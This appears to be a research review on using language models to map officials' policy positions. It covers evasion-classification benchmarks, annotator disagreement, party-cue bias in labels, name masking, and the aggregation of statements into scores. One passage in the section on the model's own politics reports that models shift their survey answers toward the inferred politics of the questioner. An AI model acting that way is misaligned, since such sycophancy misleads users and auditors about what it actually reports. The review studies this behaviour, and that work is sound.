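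Kawada's system, AsymVerify, used GPT-5.2 and rechecked only the labels that the model gave with less than 95% confidence. It changed a clear label to ambivalent if it judged that reasonable readers could disagree about what the speaker had said. For answers labelled ambivalent, it checked whether the first substantive sentence answered the question. AsymVerify scored 0.85 on 237 answers. In *KCLarity at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Sage and Greco (2026) gave the same model a single prompt with no examples and scored 0.74 on the same answers, so results on this task depend heavily on how the model is used.

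Language models also did better with more context. In *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Turk, Miquet-Westphal and Kosseim, 2026), including everything the interviewer had just said, rather than only the question being assessed, raised macro-F1 by an average of 4.7 points across models. Small classifiers remained competitive at judging clarity but not at identifying the type of evasion. The one described in *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Stefan and Nisioi, 2026) scored 0.80 on clarity and 0.51 on evasion type.

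| Team | Method | Clarity | Nine types |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeleAI | Language model in stages, doubtful cases re-examined | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| AsymVerify | GPT-5.2, low-confidence labels rechecked | 0.85 | Not entered |
| CSE-UOI | Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash vote | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| CLaC | GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 vote | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| SG-UniBuc-NLP | Small trained classifier | 0.80 | 0.51 |
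| KCLarity | GPT-5.2, one prompt, no examples | 0.74 | 0.50 |

*PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, September 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the 308 older English answers and on a new collection of answers by Romanian presidents. With a few examples in the prompt and the types converted to clarity levels, GPT-5.4 scored 0.76 in both languages. On the nine types, it scored 0.63 in English and 0.67 in Romanian. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better.

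### A match with any annotator

CLARITY counts a prediction as correct if it matches any annotator's label. If two annotators call an answer "dodging" and one calls it "implicit", a system is correct with either label. The rule affects the nine types most, because annotators often disagree on them. In the 308 older answers, all three annotators chose the same type for 125, two of the three agreed for 150, and all three differed for 33.

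The result for the small classifier that Stefan and Nisioi entered in the contest depended on the scoring rule. It matched at least one annotator on 59.1% of the answers, but where a majority label existed, it matched that label on only 44.0%.

Accepting any annotator's label as correct is fair to a system that gives a defensible minority reading. But it also credits a system for repeating one annotator's mistake, and when all three annotators differ, it gives a random guess three chances in nine of being correct. A position map can't use this rule because it has to print one label beside the official's name. Comparing the system's label with the majority's is stricter and better reflects how a typical reader would see a published label.

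### Clear or ambivalent?

Models judging clarity mostly err by confusing ambivalent answers with clear replies. In the system of Tzouvaras and colleagues, 46 of the 53 errors on the 308 older answers were of this kind, and none confused a clear reply with a clear refusal. Kawada found the same pattern when he ran his method with a cheaper model, GLM-4.7. Its 76 errors included 42 ambivalent answers labeled as clear and 22 clear replies labeled as ambivalent.

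The 42 errors matter more for a map of officials' positions. GLM-4.7 labelled 99 answers as clear replies, and 42 of them (42%) were ambivalent in the reference labels. The rate should be lower for GPT-5.2, which scored higher, but a map built this way would credit some officials with commitments they had avoided making.

Confident wording can mislead a classifier. In *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, Syed and Pedersen (2026) examined the errors of their small trained classifier. In February 2016 a reporter asked Barack Obama whether he would consider a recess appointment, which bypasses a Senate vote, if the Senate refused his nominee a hearing. He replied that there was "more than enough time to go through regular order" and that he expected hearings and a vote. The classifier labeled this a clear reply, though he never said whether he would consider the appointment. It also failed to recognize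 Jimmy Carter's reply in September 1980, "Yes. The United States is not going to apologize," as clear.

Language models that reason step by step can also read too much into an answer. Tran and Dinh describe a speaker who was asked whether budget pressure might compromise American plans for Asia and responded by talking about priorities and alliances. Grok-4-Fast inferred a "no" from this, while the annotators saw only general talk.

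Human annotators have trouble with the same boundary. They almost never confused a clear reply with a clear refusal (kappa 0.97). Thomas and colleagues report a kappa of 0.71 for clear replies against ambivalent ones and 0.65 for ambivalent answers against refusals, though Sage and Greco reverse these two figures. Models also make more errors where annotators disagree. Tzouvaras and colleagues' system mislabelled 11% of answers when all three annotators agreed about clarity and 33% when they split two to one.

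The Romanian collection allows a rough comparison with trained people. An expert labelled 85 answers independently, and the three annotators matched the expert's clarity label 94–95% of the time and the exact type 85–89%. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.67 suggest that trained people are still ahead, although they are a different measure on a different set of answers. The annotators also had an advantage because they had practised for weeks and discussed hard cases with the same expert.

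### Central bankers

Central bankers hedge deliberately because a plain promise about interest rates can move markets immediately and embarrass the bank later. Researchers label a central banker's statement *hawkish* if it supports tighter policy, usually higher interest rates, and *dovish* if it supports looser policy.

A single label for a statement mixes up tone, guidance and uncertainty. *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026) measures these separately in statements by Copom, the committee that sets interest rates at Brazil's central bank. The committee's August 2026 statement was hawkish in tone, but its guidance about the next decision pointed in no clear direction. The same separation would help with politicians' statements, since a politician's alarm about AI is a poor guide to how they will vote.

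Another way to handle hedges is to make the model follow explicit rules. *Ornithologist* (Jones 2025), a working paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, guides a language model through decision trees written in advance by people, so a reader can trace how it reached each label. The resulting scores contained information about the later path of the bank's interest rate and about market expectations. This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the model labels statements correctly. Rising inflation makes a bank both talk tougher and raise rates, so even a crude measure of tone would predict rates to some extent. Checking a map of lawmakers' positions only against their later votes has the same problem, since party alone predicts many votes.

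*Jawboning the Fed* (2026) compares models with human readers on a related task, labelling news articles about pressure from US administrations on the Federal Reserve. Three people received the same instructions as the models and worked without seeing the models' labels or each other's. The paper compares each person with each of three models (DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen) on 224 articles. This is a good design because it can show whether a model differs from people more than people differ from one another. But the only labels were dovish, hawkish and not relevant. Neither the people nor the models could label an article as pointing both ways, so the test does not measure how well they recognise hedged statements.

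### When competent readers disagree

In 2006 a reporter asked George W. Bush whether he would campaign against Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut senator who had supported the Iraq war. Bush said, "I'm going to stay out of Connecticut." Two CLARITY annotators labelled this as dodging, and the third labelled it implicit. Grok-4-Fast also chose implicit, which counted as an error because it differed from the majority label. Tran and Dinh think the implicit label is at least as defensible, and they seem to be right, since staying out of Connecticut means not campaigning there.

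Some disagreements come from loose rules or hard material, and better preparation removes them. Annotators of the Romanian answers agreed more than those of the English ones, with an overall kappa of 0.84 against 0.64 on clarity and 0.68 against 0.48 on the types. Ștefan and Nisioi had discarded every question with several parts, screened the annotators with a quiz, and held three sessions to discuss disputed cases. Agreement was still low on two types, deflection (0.36) and general answers (0.46), and more training would probably not produce full agreement on those.

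Whether a statement has a single correct label depends on what the map is meant to record. If it records what the official privately intended, there may be a right answer, but her words won't always be enough to determine it, and some officials haven't made up their minds. If it records what her words commit her to, a good set of rules will settle most cases. If it records how voters would understand her, and they would disagree, the correct answer is that split rather than any single label.

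CLARITY defines an ambivalent answer as one that allows several interpretations. When two careful annotators call an answer clear and a third calls it ambivalent, a majority vote labels it clear, but the disagreement is some evidence that it was not. Tzouvaras and colleagues used inconsistent labels as a signal of ambivalence. Their system changed Gemini's vote to "ambivalent" when Grok gave inconsistent labels over five attempts and Gemini's responses were not among the shortest quarter in the whole set. In the contest, about 81% of the answers that triggered this rule were ambivalent in the reference labels, compared with 49% of all answers.

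### Guess, show the spread or abstain

Publishers have good reasons to print a best guess for every official. Leaving out officials who hedge would make Congress look more decided than it is, and would often omit the members whose votes are still open. It would also reward evasion, because officials could avoid being listed by being vague. Blanks also make tests hard to compare, since a system that skips difficult cases will look accurate. For a total such as the number of senators likely to support a bill, guesses are useful even if some are wrong, as long as the errors don't lean to one side.

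GLM-4.7 did, however, tend to err by finding commitments that were not there. An entry under a person's name is a claim about that person, so opposite errors elsewhere on the map don't make up for a false one. Thomas and colleagues warn against using model labels as stand-alone evidence about politicians, and Ștefan and Nisioi discourage using their Romanian data that way.

Simple arithmetic helps in deciding when to abstain. Suppose a right label is worth 1 to the publisher, a blank is worth 0 and a wrong label costs c. Publishing a label that has a probability p of being right is worth p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if

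p > c ÷ (1 + c)

If a wrong label is four times as bad as a right one is good, the publisher should print only labels that are more than 80% likely to be right.

Estimating p is hard because a model's stated confidence is a poor guide. Stefan and Nisioi's small classifier averaged about 0.9 confidence even on its wrong answers. GLM-4.7's labels were right 81% of the time when it reported at least 95% confidence and 76% when it reported less, although Kawada's system had already rechecked the less confident labels.

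Whether different models agree is a much better guide to which labels are correct. Before Tzouvaras and colleagues added their correction for hedged answers, their two models disagreed on 32 of the 237 contest answers, and the system was right on only 15 of those (47%). On the other 205 it was right 86% of the time. With the 80% threshold, a publisher would print the labels the models agreed on and send the rest to a person. When Grok and Gemini reviewed each other's reasoning on 50 disputed answers, the debate corrected eight labels and made eight correct ones wrong, so it is no substitute for human review.

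A publisher can also report how many readers chose each reading. Sage and Greco argue that a majority vote throws away useful information when the disagreement is legitimate, and they suggest training systems on the whole distribution of annotators' labels. On a map, the senator's entry on a federal standard might read "conditional support (four readers), no position (one reader)", beside her exact words. The readings should come from different people, or at least from different models. Running one model five times mostly measures its consistency, and it can give the same answer every time to a sentence that human readers disagree about.

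Spreads cost more to produce and make a map of 535 members harder to read at a glance, but they are worth the trouble for disputed entries. One map of Congress's views on AI later reclassified Representative Dave Min. When an entry changes like that, a stored spread lets readers see whether the old label was a close call. For a total across Congress, the publisher can count the disputed members both ways and print the range.

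## How a speaker's party and reputation change the label

Information about a speaker's party changes how both people and language models interpret the speaker's words. A *party cue* is a party label or name in the text that identifies the speaker. Almost every source for a position map contains one, because transcripts, posts and press releases include the official's name. The clearest evidence of its effect comes from an experiment that kept the wording the same and changed only the party.

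### One sentence, five versions

In 2018, the political scientists Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik and Thomas Meyer published the original experiment, which tested human coders. They took 200 statements about immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos and removed everything that named the party. Ten coders marked each statement as positive towards immigration, negative, or neutral or unclear. Some read, for example, "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". Others read the same sentence beginning "We Greens", or naming the centre-left Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party.

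Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, gave the same statements and instructions to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, which date from 2023 and 2024. Each person had seen only one version of a statement, but the models could label all five versions because each answer came from a fresh session. The researchers ran the full set ten times per model and kept the majority label. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from the version that named no party.

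| Party named | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Did human coders shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −10.9 | Yes, towards positive |
| Social Democrats | +6.7 | −5.6 | No |
| People's Party | Slightly down | Slightly up | No |
| Freedom Party | −15.9 | +17.2 | Yes, towards negative |

The models therefore coded the same 200 statements as about 30 points more favourable to immigration under the Green name than under the Freedom Party's. People's codings shifted only for the two parties at the extremes, and by less. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the study, compared people and models using the same statistical method. For a statement of middling tone, the Green label raised the chance of a "positive" coding by 22 points among people and 45.6 among models. These figures exceed the 13.9 in the table because a label can easily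 change how a middling statement is coded, while the table averages over many statements that were clearly positive or negative.

The models' labels also shifted in one direction. Adding the Social Democrats' name turned 18% of GPT-4o's neutral labels positive and none negative. People changed similar shares of their neutral labels to positive and to negative, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency than a response to the party.

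Agreement between models and people was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.56 for Llama 3.1, 0.55 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o's score was 0.68 when the statement carried the Social Democrats' name and 0.37 when it carried the Freedom Party's. The Llama models gave almost identical answers all ten times, so repeating a run would not have exposed the problem.

The study had no correct answers to compare the labels with, so it doesn't show which ones were right. Telling the models to ignore the party did not remove its effect. The effect did depend on the subject. In 200 statements from debates and press releases on mostly less divisive issues, party names had no consistent effect. AI policy probably falls between the more and less divisive issues. American politicians disagree about it within their parties, but a model may still expect Democrats to favour regulation.

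### Newer models

The Austrian experiment does not appear to have been repeated on the leading models of 2026, and the closest tests give conflicting results. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) put the names of 984 politicians into sentences whose wording alone determined the correct label. For example, a sentence about undisclosed business ties describes a conflict of interest, whoever the politician is. Across sixteen open models, right-wing politicians received less favorable labels and left-wing politicians more favorable ones. The bias was stronger in larger models and weaker in models trained to follow instructions.

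The bias scores compare each name with the average name, so they don't measure how many labels were wrong. The politicians were the subjects of the sentences, not the speakers, so the test is better evidence about reputation than about party cues.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found no such effect in GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They showed the three models and 505 people news comments, some containing logical fallacies, and varied whether the label credited a human, an AI or both. People rated the logic of the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when the label credited a human and 2.40 when there was no label. The models' ratings hardly changed. But the topics were politically neutral, and a label such as "written by AI" doesn't suggest which side the writer takes. The older models were also steady when the subject was not divisive.

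The party effect therefore probably persists in current models on divisive subjects, though nobody has measured its size. A publisher can measure it on its own statements with the swapping test described below.

### What the reader expects and what the words add

Vallejo Vera and Driggers trace the effect to training. Party names often appear near certain positions in the text that models learn from, so a name makes a model expect the matching position. Statisticians call such an expectation a *prior* and combine it with evidence, here the words of the statement:

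odds of support after the statement = odds of support in the speaker's party × r

The odds are the chance of support divided by the chance of opposition. The number r is how many times more likely a supporter is than an opponent to say those words.

Suppose two parties have 50 members each, and 80% of party A and 20% of party B favour an AI bill, while the rest oppose it. Every member says, "We have to get this right." Supporters and opponents are equally likely to say this, so r is 1 and the statement gives no evidence of a member's position. The reader still believes that each member of A has an 80% chance of being a supporter and each member of B a 20% chance. If the reader must pick the likelier label, they will label everyone in A a supporter and everyone in B an opponent.

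Party A actually had 40 supporters and 10 opponents, and party B had 10 supporters and 40 opponents. The map shows everyone in party A as a supporter and everyone in party B as an opponent. Its labels are 80% accurate, but all 20 errors fall on members who disagree with their party. Someone who read only the words would have labeled all 100 members "none".

Clearer words help, but the same words go further for one party than for the other.

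| r | Chance that a member of A supports the bill | Chance that a member of B supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 89% | 33% |
| 4 | 94% | 50% |
| 8 | 97% | 67% |

A member of party B gets the label "support" only for words that a supporter is more than four times as likely as an opponent to say. A member of party A gets it even for words that an opponent is more likely to say, if the opponent is less than four times as likely to say them.

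Models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, but it fits the Austrian results. Statements that were neutral without a party name were the most likely to change when one was added, and party names mattered little where there was no clear expectation. Sometimes the expectation outweighs even a clear statement. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) discusses a test in which a model gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when no author was named, but 0% when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". The model's explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to share the government's position. The test measured agreement rather than stance extraction, but a map of officials' positions that treated surprising statements this way would misrepresent dissenters.

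### Why such a map is weak evidence of polarisation

If the model saw party names, part of the gap between the parties on the map may have come from the model's expectations about each party. The map therefore cannot serve as independent evidence that the parties are polarised. Checking the map against party membership does not solve this problem, because a model that relied on party names would also score well on that check.

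Publishing probabilities instead of labels would correct the totals in the example, since the true shares are 80% and 20%. But the totals would be right only because the model already assumed those shares. If half of party B had since come to support the bill, the model would still return 20% for the same empty sentence.

A model's expectations about politicians can go out of date. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?*, Yeste, Greco and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b play 791 invented people, most of them not Spanish, and react to posts credited to three Spanish party leaders. The researchers used the reactions to infer how left-wing, centrist and right-wing characters ranked the leaders. The right-wing characters' ranking matched that of right-wing respondents in every monthly Spanish survey from April 2022 to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 surveys since then, as those respondents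 warmed to the far-right leader Santiago Abascal. The timing is consistent with the model's knowledge ending in June 2024, though Yeste and colleagues note that the comparison cannot prove this is the cause.

Combining statements makes this error worse, because the model labels each empty remark separately and adds the party's average position to the record each time.

Inflated gaps also appear in research on news. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels of political articles. Models given no examples overstated the size of effects, even where their labels and the human labels agreed on the direction. For one election-related group of topics, the model labels showed an effect that was absent from the human labels. Training models further on human labels reduced the overstatement but did not eliminate it.

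### What the speaker's identity adds

Hiding the speaker's identity removes information that often settles what a vague remark means. Vallejo Vera and Driggers give the example "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants", which suggests helping immigrants when a left-wing party says it and restricting immigration when a far-right party does. Their human coders also gave a negative label to a proposal to assess each year how many immigrants the country needs, and with what qualifications, because Austrian politicians who want less immigration often talk that way. The models labeled it neutral.

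*Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers* found that GPT-4 could interpret unspoken references in politicians' tweets using its knowledge of the context. A model without that knowledge would misread many ordinary political remarks.

In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models*, Yang, Han and Baldwin (2025) gave models speeches from the European Parliament and asked how the speaker had voted, with and without naming the speaker's political group. Naming the group raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 76% to 87% for the right-wing ECR group and from 80% to 85% for the far-right ID group. Accuracy barely changed for the centre-left group, and Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, did slightly worse on ECR with the label.

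This is good evidence that party helps to predict votes, but weaker evidence that it helps a model understand a speech, because members of a group voted the same way about 95% of the time. A rule that predicted each member would vote with their group's majority was right 88% of the time without using the speeches, while GPT-4o was right 84% of the time using the speeches without group labels. When Yang and colleagues removed the speeches, accuracy fell to about 50%, no better than chance. But the models then had only the topic and the speaker's gender, so the test doesn't show how accurate they would have been with the group label alone.

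A model seldom needs the speaker's party to label the stance of a single statement, but knowing who the speaker is helps when working out the official's overall position. The official's own votes and earlier remarks are better evidence than the party's average, because they can show where the official disagrees with the party. If a publisher uses party to fill gaps, it should do so only once, at the later step of working out the position, and mark the entry as a guess.

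### Masking and swapping names

A publisher can find out how much its labels depend on the speaker by labelling the same statements three times.

1. Label each statement as published, with the name and party visible.
2. Replace the name, the party and other giveaways with placeholders, and label it again.
3. Attach each party's label in turn to the masked text, and label it again.
4. Count how many labels change between versions, and in which direction.
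5. Have people read the full source for each statement whose label changed, and decide which label is right.

The two versions in step 3 use identical words, so changes in the label between them show the effect of the party cue. A change between steps 1 and 2 is harder to interpret, because masking removes useful context along with the bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) had this problem when it tested models' judgments of texts about international conflicts. Masking the countries lowered Claude's scores by 0.25 points, compared with 0.05 for invented countries, but the design could not separate the model's prior views from its legitimate knowledge. Step 5 separates them. Dissenters are the most useful cases, because if the name improves labels for loyal members and worsens them for dissenters, the model is relying on the party's average.

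Thorough masking is difficult. In *Poli-Bias*, the model GLM-4.7 identified both countries in about 45% of the texts on active conflicts when the researchers masked only the countries' names, and in 10% when they also replaced leaders, capitals and other telling details. In American politics, the argument itself often reveals the speaker's party. In the study of political tweets described above, GPT-4 identified a US politician's party from a single tweet with 93% accuracy. *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) reports 89% accuracy per speaker when a program combined its predictions for all of a person's speeches.

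Sage and Greco compared replacing every name in an interview with "[PERSON]" to giving each person a numbered placeholder. Numbered placeholders are better for identifying stances, because "[PERSON] told [PERSON] that the bill was a mistake" doesn't show who held the view.

Replacing real names with made-up ones is another option. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and had seven models judge the sentiment towards each politician. Using fictional names matched for sex, birth year and country made the models more consistent and usually slightly more accurate. But the researchers had kept only sentences that made sense with any politician's name, so removing the real names took away little useful context.

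Swapping speakers' names can produce implausible combinations. Yeste and colleagues showed a model 1,075 posts by Spain's three main party leaders, first with no author and then under each leader's name. A post that speaks for the government, for example, fits only the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. At least 46% of the posts were implausible under one or more of the names, and the model's support fell most for those mismatches, so part of the drop may reflect confusion about the mismatch rather than hostility to the leader. A publisher should run the swap on statements that a member of either party could have made, which are also the ones most susceptible to party cues.

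For a map of officials' positions, it is probably safest to publish the stance labels the model gives when the speaker's identity is hidden, and to have a person review every label that changes when the identity is shown.

### The model's own politics

A model can have its own political leanings, but these are separate from how it reads other people's statements. A model that would argue against a border wall can still correctly label a senator's speech as support for one. Studies of political bias often measure only the model's own opinions.

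*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 4,600 X posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with equal numbers from ruling and opposition blocs. Each model identified the stance in each post and then gave its own stance. Five of the seven prompts offered multiple-choice answers, and the other two asked for a written reply or comment. The researchers discarded cases in which a model contradicted itself across prompts. Most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian politicians and to oppose those from Russia's ruling party.

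These results show which politicians the models side with, not how often they misread a post. Someone mapping officials' positions should ask only what stance the post expresses. The study does include a small test of reading. Osman and colleagues used another model, Gemma 3 27B, to classify the replies and comments, and people judged it correct on 31 of 35 replies and 28 of 35 comments. A fairly small model therefore made some mistakes even on texts written to express a view.

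A model's political leaning is also hard to measure. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, collected 88,110 answers from eleven older models and found that those trained to follow instructions generally leaned left, though the measurements changed with the wording of the prompt. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, on 24 international issues and found that their stances stayed the same across prompting methods in only 118 of 216 cases. DeepSeek sided with the Chinese government on issues where most of the other models opposed it. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that models describe themselves as centrist while their answers to individual questions place them on the libertarian left, so asking a model about its politics isn't enough.

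A model's answers also depend on who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) told models that survey questions came from various kinds of people, including researchers at a progressive and a conservative think tank. The models' answers moved towards the Republican side as the supposed questioner became more conservative. A labelling prompt should therefore not mention the politics of the publisher or its readers.

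It is much less clear whether these leanings cause labelling errors. The name-swapping studies show that models treat left- and right-wing politicians differently, but that could come from the politicians' reputations in the training text rather than from political bias in the model. Ng, Cruickshank and Lee (2025), in *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance*, found that accuracy at classifying stance differed between politically oriented tasks, but mainly between datasets, with models and prompts performing similarly on each. Accuracy was also lower when the target was ambiguous, so someone mapping officials' positions may gain more from rewriting a vague target than from looking for a politically neutral model.

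Researchers can check directly whether party affects the label by counting errors separately by party and by direction. Suppose a model misreads 5% of Democrats' statements supporting a bill as opposition, but 15% of Republicans' supportive statements. Its overall accuracy might look acceptable, but its labels would understate Republican support for the bill. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 140 hand-labelled supportive statements from each party.

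## From single statements to a score for each official

Once every statement has a stance label, someone has to combine the labels into one position per official. The rule for combining them can change the result even when every label is correct. Suppose the target is "AI companies should have to test systems before release", and support counts as +1, opposition as −1 and no stance as 0. Senator A opposed testing once, early on, then supported it in five remarks and took no side in six others. Senator B supported it in his only remark. Senator C opposed it eight times in 2024 and supported it eight times in 2026.

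| Rule | Senator A | Senator B | Senator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the labels up | +4 | +1 | 0 |
| Take the most common label | None | Support | Tie |
| Average all the labels | +0.33 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Average only the labels that take a side | +0.67 | +1.00 | 0 |
| Take the latest label that takes a side | Support | Support | Support |

Adding the labels makes A the strongest supporter, mainly because she talks the most. Averaging them makes B the strongest, based on one sentence. A's most common label is "none", although she backed testing five times. Only the last rule shows that C changed his mind, which is the most important fact about him.

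Averaging assumes that an official has one fixed position and that each statement is an imperfect measurement of it. This assumption is reasonable for a broad scale such as left to right, where each of a hundred posts reveals a little. It is a poor one for a named bill, where the latest clear statement is usually better evidence than the average, and a vote is better still. A score such as +0.5 also can't record conditions, for example that a senator supports testing only for the largest companies.

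Another option is to give a model everything the official has said and ask for one score. The model can then account for a reversal, or give a prepared speech more weight than a joke. But a reader cannot trace the score back to particular sentences, and one misreading can distort the result because there are no other scores to average it with.

### What averaging repairs

Suppose a model scores each statement from 0 to 100, and its scores are typically off by 20 points in either direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error of an average over n statements is

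20 ÷ √n

With 25 statements, the random error in the average shrinks to 4 points. If the model also scores every statement 5 points too high, averaging does not reduce that error, because it is the same in every score.

| Statements | Random error | Constant lean | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 | 20.6 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 11.2 |
| 25 | 4 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 |
| 400 | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |

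The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. Using 400 statements instead of 25 takes sixteen times the work and reduces the error by only about a point.

The errors on one person's statements are also rarely independent. If their pairwise correlation is 0.2, the random error in an average of 25 statements is 9.6 points instead of 4, and adding more statements cannot bring it below 8.9.

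A lean that is the same for everyone doesn't change how officials rank, but it can change who counts as a supporter if the map has a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50, a 5-point lean toward support would misclassify officials with true scores between 45 and 50 as supporters. A lean that differs by party, like the one party cues can cause, also distorts comparisons between parties.

### Left–right scores and party manifestos

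Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, tested the averaging method on a broad left-right scale. They gave models tweets by members of Congress one at a time and asked for a score from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if the tweet had no political content. Each senator's score was the average over a random sample of 100 of their tweets. They scored manifestos and speeches the same way, one sentence at a time.

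| Texts | Scale | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 899 tweets by members of Congress | Left to right | Ratings by 597 online participants |
| 100 tweets from each of 98 senators | Left to right | The senators' roll-call votes |
| 18 British party manifestos | Economic and social policy | Codings by political scientists |
| 36 European Parliament speeches in 10 languages | Against to for a subsidy | Ratings by online workers |

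The best models' scores correlated above 0.90 with these benchmarks. On single tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four or more people. Scoring the 900 tweets in the original sample cost $1.50 with GPT-4, while the human ratings cost £1,626.

The test on senators is the most relevant to a map of officials. Votes are also a strong benchmark because they don't depend on how anyone reads a text, so the match cannot be explained by people and models reading in similar ways. But a left–right score is a poor substitute for a position on a policy that divides a party, as AI regulation does.

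Newer systems don't always do better. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeated the manifesto and speech tests in October 2026 with several systems, including one called JEV. JEV's correlations on the manifestos were 0.97 for economic policy and 0.92 for social policy, slightly below GPT-4o's published 0.98 and 0.94. On the speeches, JEV's correlation was 0.81, well below GPT-4o's 0.93.

Benoit and colleagues instead had models read whole documents, using 235 manifestos in 21 languages. Three models each wrote a short English summary of what a manifesto said on an issue, and each model then scored all three summaries from 1 to 7. The researchers did this once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. This gave up to 18 scores per issue, which they averaged. The next table compares the correlation between these averages and expert ratings with the correlation between two random halves of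 the experts.

| Issue | Models and experts | Two halves of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Social policy | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| European Union | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Immigration | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Taxes and spending | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Environment | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Decentralisation | 0.49 | 0.78 |

Benoit and colleagues treat the right-hand column as the most a model could reasonably achieve. That limit is probably a little low, because an average from half the experts is noisier than one from all of them. This would explain how the models beat it on two issues. On five of the six issues, the models did about as well as the test can measure. In a summary for the *American Journal of Political Science*, the researchers report that correlations between the first run and a second one three months later were mostly above 0.95.

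Decentralisation, meaning more power for regions and local government, was the exception. Experts placed parties across the whole scale, but nearly every manifesto favoured decentralisation. The Manifesto Project's hand-coded labels show the same pattern, so the models were probably reading the manifestos correctly. Parties that would rather keep power in the capital don't say so in their manifestos. The same problem occurred to a lesser degree with environmental policy.

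Officials' statements on AI probably have the same gap, since hardly anyone opposes AI safety in public. More text or a better model cannot fix this. A map needs targets that people are willing to oppose openly, such as a licensing requirement, or evidence such as votes and bill sponsorship.

A model can score a whole document well only if it finds the relevant passage. When Benoit and colleagues skipped the summaries and asked models to score the full manifesto directly, the results were substantially worse, and the models answered "NA" far more often. Le Mens and Gallego also found that scoring a whole manifesto with one prompt did worse than averaging the scores of its sentences, but scoring all of a senator's tweets with one prompt did about as well as averaging the scores of individual tweets. Both studies used models from 2023 to 2025, and current ones handle long texts better.

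Counting labelled sentences is the weakest of these methods. When parties form a coalition, their joint agreement should fall between the members' positions. Across 23 agreements, the models' scores placed it there 64% of the time, compared with 38% for scores computed from hand-labelled sentences.

Models also differed in how readily they inferred positions that a manifesto didn't state. Summaries by GPT-4o led to a missing score 9% of the time, against 16% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o often noted that a manifesto didn't mention an issue and then inferred a position from the party's general ideology. When scoring officials, this would assign the party's position to someone who had said nothing on the issue, so the prompt should forbid such inferences.

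### Scores from parliamentary speech

Speeches are closer than manifestos to the material used for most maps. Engström, Axelsson and colleagues (*Speech-Based Measurement of Polarization Using Text-as-Data*, 2026) checked scores from Swedish parliamentary speeches against a survey in which MPs rated policy proposals from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad). For each MP and proposal, a search program picked the three most relevant passages from the year before the survey. A model then chose the answer that best matched the MP's expressed view, or "no opinion". The researchers averaged the answers by party for seven surveys between 1998 and 2022 and four issues: nuclear power, NATO, defence spending and refugees.

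| Model | Rank correlation with the survey | Average error on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 0.44 | 1.00 |

The two GPT models ranked the parties well, and their scores barely changed when the prompt was reworded or the order of the answers was reversed. The other two models were much less accurate, and Mistral's scores also changed a lot with the prompt. Because both were small, their results are a reason to test a small model before using it, but not evidence against open models in general.

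GPT-4.1 scored nearly every party 0.2 to 0.6 points too high, where a higher score means more disapproval of the proposal. Engström and colleagues suggest that politicians take more extreme positions in public than in a confidential survey. That may be true, but the evidence here doesn't clearly support it, because the average distance between the most and least favourable parties was slightly smaller in GPT-4.1's scores (2.76 points) than in the survey (2.88). A bias in the model or the method seems at least as likely an explanation.

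The scores were also less reliable for changes over time. GPT-4.1's scores closely tracked the rise and fall of party polarisation on refugees, with a correlation of 0.96, but not on NATO (0.21) or nuclear power (−0.04). These correlations are rough because they rest on only seven surveys. But a method that ranks parties correctly in a typical year can still miss when they move apart, which readers of a map often want to know.

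All of these results are for party averages. Engström and colleagues did not validate the scores of individual MPs, and they note that differences within a party may be substantial.

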